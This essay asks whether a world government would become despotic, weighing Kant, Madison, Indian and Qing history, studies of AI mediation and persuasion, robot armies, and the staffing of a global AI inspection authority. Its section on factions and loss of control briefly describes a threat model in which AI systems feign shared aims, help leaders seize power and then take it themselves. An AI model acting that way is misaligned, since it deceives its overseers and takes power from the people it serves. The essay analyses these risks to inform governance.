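These findings carry over to a world state only in part. They compare towns with cities, and the world has thousands of times more people than most cities. In most democracies, turnout is higher in national elections than in local ones, so size by itself doesn't keep people from voting. National governments decide more important things and get more news coverage. Elections to the European Parliament are perhaps a closer parallel to world politics. Turnout in 2024 was about 51%, well below that in most member countries' national elections. That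 could be an effect of distance, but voters may also stay at home because the result doesn't directly choose a government. A world government would decide important things, so the municipal evidence is more relevant to whether people would expect it to listen to them than to whether they would vote.

### Madison's case for a large republic

James Madison reversed the argument from size in Federalist No. 10, published on 22 November 1787, by arguing that a large republic was better than a small one. He worried about factions, which he defined as groups of citizens, even majorities, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others. A government could prevent factions by abolishing liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone the same opinions, which he thought impossible. He concluded that it had to control their effects.

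Madison argued that in a small republic, a single interest can easily form a majority and oppress everyone else. A larger republic contains so many interests that a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and if it does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. Montesquieu had complained that a large republic sacrifices the public good to a thousand private views, but Madison regarded that variety as a protection. He also expected large electorates to have more good candidates to choose from, but conceded that a representative of too many people would know too little about local conditions.

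A world state would have more variety than any existing republic, since no religion, language or nation includes a majority of humanity. Madison relied on such variety to make it hard for a majority to unite and oppress other citizens. But it would also be hard for a majority to unite to remove a despot, a difficulty Kant relied on citizens to overcome. AI translation and cheap communication would help both kinds of majority to form.

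India is the best evidence that the public can restrain a ruler in a very large state. In 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. When she called an election in 1977, voters removed her party from power and she lost her own seat. In 2020 parliament passed three laws on the sale of farm produce. Farmers could see how the laws would affect them, and they camped outside Delhi for about a year until the government repealed the laws.

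India's electorate grew from about 173 million in the first general election of 1951–52 to about 968 million in 2024, while turnout rose from about 45% to about 66%. This is strong evidence against any claim that public attention must fade once a population reaches a certain size. India's record is less reassuring about despotism, because Indira Gandhi chose to hold the 1977 election, and a ruler who expected to lose might not have held it.

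### The case for a democratic world government

Supporters of a democratic world government can reply to Rousseau that a very small share in a decision is better than none. A farmer in Bangladesh has no vote in the countries whose emissions help flood his fields. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Global Democracy* (2008), argues for a directly elected world parliament with sovereign power. He thinks humanity needs a world government to deal with war, global injustice and environmental damage.

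The political theorist Luis Cabrera puts more weight on people whom their own governments ignore. *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020) draws on the ideas of B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, and on the efforts of Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, to take their complaints to the United Nations. Someone whose neighbours are the oppressors may find a distant institution easier to approach than a local one, which is a serious objection to Tocqueville's faith in the township. But a world state would remove the option these Dalit activists had of appealing to a body outside the state.

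Tännsjö later accepted a much greater risk, arguing in *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023) that a world government may have to begin as a despotism and become democratic afterwards. The plan works only if the world public can make the despot give up power, which Fang's argument gives reasons to doubt, or if the despot does so willingly, which Kant's remarks about power and judgement give reasons to doubt.

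### AI mediators

Careful public discussion has always involved few people. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Open consultations reach more people, but most participants state their own views without engaging with anyone else's. AI could make larger discussions affordable, since each additional participant adds computing costs instead of staff time.

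*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment, which tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. In groups of up to five, each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winner of this simulated election, and the system wrote a revised version. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

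*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. A human mediator can handle five opinions but not a thousand, so for mass politics, speed and cost matter more than this modest lead in quality.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest a way to include more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. Each round multiplies the number of people covered by ten, so three rounds would cover a thousand people and ten would be enough for 8 billion. But if each round preserved 90% of what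 mattered to the participants, only 35% would survive all ten, which is Williamson's control loss in the other direction, from the public to the top.

Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system seeking wide approval from a large population might produce short, bland statements. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views. Vague statements pose a more basic problem for Kant's purposes, because he wanted the public to oppose unjust laws. A despot could safely publish a statement that everyone can accept, and even claim it as a mandate.

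Later experiments with other AI facilitators gave mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with AI facilitation identified the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups had to divide money among charities. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. AI may be more useful when a group needs to find a right answer than when its members want different things. The charity experiment is also a warning that people can like a process that changes little.

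### Translation and scale

The citizens of a world state would need a way to talk to each other across thousands of languages. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) argues that good real-time translation would let many more people take part as equals. Such translation is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for a world democracy, because no staff of interpreters could provide it.

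Translation alone may not be enough for people to participate across languages and cultures. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes an online dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organisers used machine translation for the questions and had native speakers refine the translations. When they tested AI summaries of what people had said, native speakers always preferred those produced with instructions and examples in their own language. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025) found that conversations with an AI in participants' native languages increased empathy for another culture among Americans but not among Latin Americans, who tended to find the AI ignorant of their own culture. Newer models may do better, but a world government that relied on one model would have to show that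 the model understood everyone equally well.

The largest trials so far are tiny compared with a world electorate. In 2025 the Napolitan Institute and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, brought together more than 2,400 Americans, five from every congressional district, to discuss freedom and equality (Napolitan Institute, 2025). An earlier online town hall had 4,000 participants (Albergotti, 2025). American cities and states have experimented widely with new forms of participation, but Lukensmeyer (2026) notes that the national government has not adopted them.

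A world assembly chosen by lot would not need to be much bigger than a national one, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the population. An assembly of 2,400 could represent 8 billion people about as accurately as it could represent 340 million. But most people could only watch it, because even if a new assembly of 2,400 met every week for 60 years, only about one person in a thousand would ever serve.

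### Delegating the citizen's work to AI

AI could also take part in discussions for people who are too busy. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions, writes opinions and ranks proposals in their absence. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

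The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not produce more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views were replacing the users'. The comparison is rough because they had only 33 opinions from topic interviews.

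Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but revising an opinion took only a few clicks, and people who join an experimental website for AI deliberation are presumably more interested than most. The low rate of revision supports Fang's claim that participation can fail even when it is easy. It also suggests a new danger, because a world government could cite billions of contributions that hardly any citizen had read.

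Using AI to run discussions might also put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about their interest in joining discussions in which either humans or AI did tasks such as summarising arguments. Interest averaged 3.95 points and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the work. People who saw more benefits in AI minded less. People who were interested in politics or enjoyed hard thinking were keener to join, but income and education had no clear effect. But the discussions were hypothetical, and money and time may matter more when people have to give them up.

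### Persuasion by whoever governs

A government that talks to its citizens through AI can also try to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested how well AI can persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy in writing with an AI or a person, then rated their agreement again.

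| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

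The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how inaccurate the partner had been.

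Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ruler would therefore have to keep repeating the message, which used to be impossible on a world scale. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Holding one a month with each of 8 billion people would require about 14 million canvassers, each working 1,600 hours a year. AI could hold these conversations without canvassers, although many people would refuse to talk to it.

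Opposition groups could use the same tools, and cheap persuasion might help a small movement more than a rich government that can already buy publicity. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. In a world state, all these companies would be subject to the same ruler.

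### Trust without control

Good service could weaken public criticism even without propaganda. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of how officials or AI might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. When the description presented AI as helpful with routine work, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But the feeling of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points.

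Some participants also read about a drawback, such as the government becoming dependent on AI or people finding it hard to challenge its decisions. Trust then fell below the level for human officials. With human officials, 45.4% of participants felt a lack of control, compared with 81.6% of those who read about dependence. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early benefits lead governments to use more AI until the public becomes aware of the drawbacks.

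These are immediate reactions to short descriptions, and people might get used to AI officials as they have to other machines. For a world state, the favourable description is more troubling, because citizens who trust the government more but feel less able to influence it have less reason to object and less hope of succeeding if they do. This is close to the paternalistic government that Kant thought the worst despotism.

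### Means and motives

AI can remove much of the technical obstacle to a world public, leaving motive as the main problem. But citizens may need less motive than Fang supposes. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise officials. It could inspect them constantly, like a police patrol, or rely on citizens and interest groups to raise the alarm when something went wrong. A public can restrain its rulers in the second way. In India, for example, farmers followed the details of the farm laws even though most people did not.

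AI could provide such alarms cheaply. An assistant with access to a woman's personal details could check every proposed world law and alert her if a clause would cut her pension. It could put her in touch with the other people affected, whatever language they spoke. This would answer Fang's point that world laws are too abstract for people to see their effects. It would do less for people who see the effects but expect nobody to listen, and they would be right to give up if protest never changed anything.

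Each citizen gains little by paying for an independent alarm, but a ruler gains a great deal by controlling it, because he could leave the pension clause out of the message or send an assistant to argue for it. A federation could protect the alarms by letting its members, courts and newspapers run their own. The ruler of a unitary world state would have both the strongest reason to interfere with the alarms and the power to license every company that supplied them.

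## What has brought large despotic states to an end

A ruler who need not fear public criticism can still lose power if the state fails under him. Kant expected an oversized despotism to fall into anarchy, and China's Qin dynasty roughly fits his account. Its First Emperor had conquered every rival kingdom by 221 BCE and ruled through severe punishments. He died in 210. The next year, according to Sima Qian, rain delayed about 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post, and they rebelled because they believed the penalty for lateness was death. Surviving Qin statutes on labour service prescribe fines for lateness, so the story may be embellished. By 206 the dynasty had fallen and rebel leaders were fighting over the empire.

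The Qin depended on conscripts who could change sides and on an heir whom the chancellor Zhao Gao soon controlled. Later despots have also needed taxpayers, loyal officials and enough strength to hold off their neighbours. AI could reduce each of these needs.

### Weakness as protection

A government that is too weak to carry out its good orders usually can't carry out all its bad ones either. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give an everyday example. American drivers often roll past stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police officers can choose to ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and a recall in 2022 ended it, which held the software to a standard that would seem draconian for people.

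Bullock and colleagues fear that "perfect enforcement" of this kind could make many tolerable laws oppressive, though they also expect it to expose bad laws and prompt legislators to change them. A despot has no legislature that can make him change a bad law. If he bans criticism of himself, his subjects' main protection is that he can't enforce the ban everywhere.

Weak government does not reliably protect people, however. Under the Qing, for example, weak central control let magistrates impose surcharges on peasants. AI that stopped the surcharges would have helped the peasants, unless the emperor had then used it to collect the same money himself.

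### Soldiers who refuse orders

In March 1917 the tsar of Russia, the largest country in the world, ordered the garrison of Petrograd, his capital, to put down strikes and bread riots. Some of the troops fired on the crowds. The next day one regiment mutinied and others joined it. The tsar could not punish them without other soldiers to do it, and he abdicated three days later.

Such refusals do not always happen or succeed. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army cleared the streets. Iran's security forces obeyed similar orders in January 2026.

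Forethought argues that AI could remove a ruler's need for obedient soldiers. Even dictators now depend on other people, but robots that could do everything a soldier does might all be controlled by one person. A ruler would not have to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene. The robots might also be affordable. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

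An example with invented figures shows how this would change the odds. Suppose a ruler needs 20 regiments to fire on a crowd, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All 20 would obey only about 12% of the time. If 20 robot regiments ran identical copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing, they would obey or refuse together, so all 20 would obey 90% of the time. Human refusals also spread, as they did in Petrograd, which makes a partial mutiny more dangerous than it would be if each regiment decided independently. The ruler could also test the AI on simulated massacres beforehand and retrain it if it refused, which he can't do with a regiment.

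Developers could instead build military AI that rejects unlawful orders. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that governments should never let autonomous weapons fire on their own citizens, and should leave any human uprising to human soldiers. In a world state everyone would be a citizen, so this rule would forbid almost every use of such weapons. A lawful world government would therefore have little reason to own them, and its subjects would be right to worry if it did.

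### Taxes and labour

Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has done as much as elections, and perhaps more, to make governments serve their people. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had to educate its population and often extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

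Rentier states are evidence of what happens when rulers do not depend on their citizens for taxes. These states live on other income, such as oil revenue. Their rulers can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics.

Even a state funded by oil needed some of its people, as events in Iran showed in 1978. Strikes by tens of thousands of oil workers cut production by more than half and deprived the shah's government of its main income. The shah left the country in January 1979. If AI and robots ran the oilfields, a strike like this would have no effect.

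Suppose repression makes people work less, so they produce 30% less. A ruler whose revenue all comes from human work loses 30% of that revenue. If AI generates nine tenths of it, he loses only 3%, which he might accept to keep the country quiet.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while a government still needs its citizens may survive after it stops needing them. A world state founded after AI had taken over most work would not have this advantage, because its citizens would have little to bargain with from the start.

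### A promise not to confiscate

Low capacity can also help a despot by making his promises believable. Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, use this idea to explain why the Qing emperors collected so little tax even though no constitution restrained them.

| Revenue per person a year, 1750–99 | Type of ruler | Grams of silver | Days of an unskilled worker's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Absolute | 4.2 | 1.3 |
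| Ottoman Empire | Absolute | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Russia | Absolute | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| Spain | Absolute | 63.1 | 10.0 |
| France | Absolute | 66.4 | 11.4 |
| England | Limited | 158.4 | 12.6 |
| Dutch Republic | Limited | 170.7 | 22.8 |

An absolute ruler can seize his officials' wealth whenever a war or rebellion empties the treasury. Officials know this, so a high salary is worth little to them. The Qing dealt with this by paying officials badly, asking for low taxes and letting them take unofficial payments that the court could not trace. Because the emperor could not find this money to seize it, officials had a reason to stay in his service. By one estimate that Ma and Rubin cite, their unofficial income was 19 times their official income.

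The core of the model fits in one line. Let W be an official's unofficial income for a year, θ the chance of a crisis the following year, and η (eta) the chance that the ruler inspects his accounts. If no revolt removes him, he can expect to keep

W × (1 − θη)

Suppose W is 100 taels and θ is 20%. If the ruler inspects only one official in ten, each can expect to keep 98 taels. If he inspects them all, each can expect to keep 80. An official who could make 90 taels in private business would serve in the first case and leave in the second.

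The Yongzheng emperor tried to replace the hidden payments with open ones. From 1724 he legalized many local surcharges, so they appeared in the accounts. Higher officials then diverted money meant for local use, and by the end of the century the government had largely abandoned the reform. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion of 1796–1804 cost nearly 150 million taels, but the treasury's reserves had peaked at just over 70 million. The Qing regularly covered such gaps as officials had feared, by confiscating property, demanding contributions from the wealthy and taking revenue from local governments.

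Officials can trust a ruler bound by law even if he knows a lot about them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer seize property at will, so the English government could monitor its excise officers closely and pay them high, open salaries. Ma and Rubin conclude that better monitoring benefits a ruler with limited powers more than an absolute one.

The theory fits these facts, but Ma and Rubin do not test it against other explanations. The table gives it only partial support. Measured in days of work, the French paid their absolute king almost as much as the English paid their limited government. The gap with England is clearer for China and the Ottoman Empire, both of which were very large. The figures would look much the same whether the Qing court could not monitor distant officials, as Sng argues, or preferred not to.

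If Ma and Rubin are right, human officials would stop trusting an absolute ruler's promise not to seize their wealth once he had AI that could trace every payment, and they might desert him if he used it. But if AI systems did the officials' work, he would no longer need to promise them anything. Merchants and farmers would also lose protection from seizure, because he could find their savings just as easily.

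Ma and Rubin warn that when absolute rulers in China did build powerful systems of monitoring and coercion, these often became tools of repression and sometimes led to disaster and instability. They consider the Qing's weak government more resilient than a totalitarian one. Their examples include the command economy behind the famine of 1959–61. But that case is poor evidence that strong despotisms collapse, because the Communist Party survived a famine that killed tens of millions and is still in power.

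### Succession

Despots have trouble arranging their succession. An heir strong enough to hold the state together is also strong enough to seize it early, and a weak one may lose it. A capable successor may also want to govern differently. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan points to Deng Xiaoping, who let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death and began moving towards a market economy. The Soviet Union collapsed six years after Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader.

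Some rulers have tried to avoid the problem of succession by extending their lives. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. North Korea solved its succession problem by passing power from father to son twice.

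80,000 Hours considers the possibility of a dictator giving an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network, with orders to pursue his goals after his death. Digital error correction, which uses spare copies to repair altered data, could keep those orders unchanged for centuries.

Identical orders can still become unclear as the world changes. If the dictator told the system to keep his party in power and the party later split, his order would not specify which half to support. A living person could have the authority to decide, but then ambitious people would fight for that post as they once fought for the throne. If nobody had that authority, nobody could correct the system when it misread the orders.

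### Rival states

In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism. A state needs wealth to be powerful, and he thought people would not produce wealth without some freedom, so a ruler with strong neighbours has to leave his subjects some freedom. His example was China, which he believed had no powerful enemy and had therefore lost every trace of freedom.

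Foreign armies have also brought down despotisms, including Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. Caplan adds that freer countries weaken despotisms more slowly too, because future leaders who see how people live there lose faith in their own system. He therefore thinks a totalitarian state, one that demands complete subservience from its whole population, has trouble lasting while other countries have different systems.

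A despot has a reason to remove this pressure by conquest. In Ma and Rubin's model, absolute rulers gain less revenue from distant territory than limited rulers do, but gain more from absorbing neighbours who might attack them. The Qing did this so successfully that they had few serious rivals until Western powers arrived in the nineteenth century.

Rivals can also help a despot. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes three totalitarian superstates whose endless war keeps them all in power. Caplan, discussing the novel in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, argues that such regimes survive by making people fear foreign enemies. A world ruler would have to invent enemies at home, which past regimes have done without much difficulty.

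AI could stop Kant's mechanism from working even while rival states exist. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its ruler could compete with his neighbours without leaving his subjects free. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them into replacing people with AI, so the danger of war might lead governments to depend less on their citizens rather than respect them more. Foreign countries could still shelter exiles and set an example, but under a world state there would be no foreign countries. A federation whose members kept their own armies would preserve some of this pressure, along with some of the risk of war that the world state was supposed to end.

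### Whether a world despotism could last

A despotic world government might last indefinitely if it had AI soldiers and workers and faced no succession crisis or foreign enemies. Forethought describes how one could arise if AI gave a single country overwhelming power. A small group could stage a coup there, take control of the rest of the world, and then replace even its own allies with AI systems.

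Rapid technological progress would make this harder to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Legislatures and courts would still work at human speed, so one group could gain a decisive advantage before they responded. The paper lists the concentration of power and the lock-in of values, through arrangements that later generations cannot undo, among the main problems to prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to act early, for example by spreading data centres across several democracies.

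The published probabilities are guesses. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years, and he admitted that this involved guesswork. He had in mind surveillance, control of behaviour and longer-lived leaders, and wrote long before current AI.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It estimates that a dictator who had the technical means and tried to entrench his rule would have a 5% chance of succeeding. If the steps in its calculation multiply, the chance that someone has the means and tries is below 20%. The overall estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other people to resist, so it would be too low if everyone found it reassuring and did nothing.

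No history of world governments exists to check these numbers against. Even the Mongols ruled only about 30% of the world's people. But simple arithmetic shows what permanence would require. If a regime has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of lasting T years is

(1 − h)^T

Suppose that rivals, internal resistance and succession each give a despotism about a 1% chance of ending in any year.

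| What could still end the regime | Risk each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 5% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Resistance and succession | 2% | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| Succession alone | 1% | 37% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| A tenth of the succession risk | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Removing rivals and resistance would make the regime much more likely to outlast a human lifetime, but it would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 0.07%. Real risks are not constant, and a regime that survived its early years might grow safer. Still, a world despotism that lasted two centuries would be very bad, and it is much easier to imagine than a permanent one.

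### Factions, failures and loss of control

Caplan doubts that most totalitarian regimes would last that long. He writes in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2* that Orwell greatly underestimated conflict within the ruling party. Forethought answers that a ruler could replace the party with AI. He would then have fewer colleagues who could betray him, but would still depend on the few people able to alter the AI. He could give the controls to several of them, who might form factions, or to one, who might replace him.

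Technical failure is another danger. Forethought points out that if one developer supplied the AI for the whole government and army, all the systems would share any security weakness. A rebel in the Qing empire had to defeat one garrison after another, but a hacker might disable every robot garrison at once. A ruler could reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, but each supplier would then have some power over him.

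The AI might also stop serving the ruler. Forethought considers a coup in which AI systems pretend to share the leaders' aims, help them take power and later take it for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control without such a plot. A ruler who relied on AI for advice, laws and enforcement might remain in charge in name only, like the Ming emperors who relied on their secretaries' drafts. Meanwhile, the state might become an organisation devoted to its own survival.

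None of this necessarily frees anyone. When the tsar fell, Russians with ordinary reasons to want bread and peace had stopped obeying him. If an AI system removed a world ruler, it would become his subjects' new master and would depend on them even less than he did.

### The narrow corridor

AI might also make a world state too weak. Bullock and colleagues start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. A state much stronger than society is a "despotic Leviathan" (Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), and a much weaker one is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights. A society stays in the corridor only if citizens become better organised as the government grows more capable.

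Advanced AI could shift the balance of power between a state and its society in either direction. It would help a government watch people and enforce its laws, but it could also help people hide. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which officials use AI to understand society while others use it to invent false identities and financial arrangements too complex to follow. Electronic payments have already made ordinary business easier for governments to see, while cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin have made some illegal business harder to stop. Private organisations that ran thousands of AI agents might also become more effective than the state and take over its work.

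The size of a state makes little difference to which tools the government and its opponents could use, but a world state would make those tools harder for opponents to get. Opponents of a government today can sometimes buy weapons and computers abroad or work from a friendly country. Under a world government, they would have to do everything in secret on territory it controls. This would make despotism more likely, unless powerful AI becomes so cheap that anyone can run it unnoticed.

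If private groups did win, the world would be divided among companies and militias with robot armies. It would have plenty of force but neither law nor freedom, a condition Kant called barbarism. This differs somewhat from the anarchy he predicted, by which he meant law and freedom without force.

AI therefore makes it more likely that a world state would become despotic, as Kant predicted, because its ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. It makes the fall into anarchy that Kant expected to follow less likely, for as long as the AI keeps working and obeys the ruler. If the AI failed after several generations, the anarchy could be worse than Kant feared, since hardly anyone would still know how to run the courts or the water supply without it.

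## How much a global AI authority would have to administer

A world state would have to tax, police and judge everyone on earth. A global AI authority, an international body with power to inspect or restrict AI development, could leave those tasks to existing governments, much like the general government Madison defended. The authority would not have to fit inheritance law to local customs or find out what villagers think of their rulers, and most people would never deal with it.

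Whether a global AI authority would run into a limit of scale depends mainly on how much compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) it takes to build a dangerous system. The authority would have to monitor only a few companies and their sites if this takes a vast data centre, but nearly everyone if a home computer is enough.

### What there is to watch

Chip production is the easiest part to oversee. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the fast memory that goes with them. China has a smaller chain of suppliers around Huawei, so inspectors would need access there too. Inspecting a few dozen factories would probably cover nearly all production.

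Data centres are more numerous. The research group Epoch AI published a list of about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and estimated that it covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. That suggests a total of a few thousand, though the list included some older machines. Very large training runs are much rarer. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies have built many more of both since then, so these counts are too low for late 2026 but give the order of magnitude.

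### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

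The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and may use only approved methods, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the proposed limit, for its R1 model of January 2025. Existing models could stay in use.

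The coalition would enforce the limits through the chips. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to report their chips, and the coalition would check the reports against sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory onwards. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to see whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

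If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but about a week to reach 10^22. The limit on chips would therefore stop most people from secretly training a model of the banned size, but not from carrying out a smaller run without the required approval.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. AI is making that estimate out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic calculated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development the month before, under human supervision. If thousands of AI agents do the experiments, an inspector can't learn much by interviewing a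 few researchers, because the evidence would be in the records of the data centre where the agents ran.

Several independent checks would be safer than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each independently caught half of all violations, a violation would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. But the methods that rely on people might all fail together if a government could frighten its engineers into silence.

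### What nuclear inspectors do

The closest existing model for this work is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA gives the following figures for these checks, known as safeguards, in 2023.

| Nuclear safeguards in 2023 | |
|---|---|
| States with agreements in force | 190 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,367 |
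| Verifications in the field | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 |
| Facilities that sent data remotely | 165 |
| Staff | 848 |
| Regular budget and extra contributions | €190 million |

More recent figures are similar. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 places in 2024, and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of its regular budget to verification in 2026. The IAEA says its core group of inspectors numbers just over 275. On the 2023 figures, the average site received about ten days of inspection a year, and the whole system, which operates without a world state, cost about 2.4 euro cents per person worldwide.

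The IAEA has begun to use AI for some of its most repetitive work. Inspectors have to review huge numbers of camera images to confirm that nothing moved when it should not have. According to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA has authorised deep-learning review of these images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It also has a chatbot that runs on the agency's own computers and a partly autonomous robot that checks spent fuel under water.

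Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, uses a similar tool. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events inspectors must examine closely in six months of footage from 700 to 11. The centre, which built the tool, says it still catches everything that matters but gives no figure for missed events. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, expect the growing volume of surveillance data to keep straining the IAEA's resources.

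### How many inspectors AI would need

The IAEA has about 0.62 staff for each site. At the same ratio, a global AI authority that had gathered the world's AI chips into 1,000 monitored data centres would need about 620 people.

MIRI's draft would require much more than ten days of inspection a year. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 5.5 employees, each working 1,600 hours a year, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 1,000 sites would take about 11,000 inspectors. The IAEA employs about two other staff, such as analysts and technicians, for every inspector. At that ratio, the total would be about 34,000.

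| Monitored sites | Staff if inspected like nuclear sites | Staff if two inspectors are always present |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 310 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 34,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,200 | 340,000 |

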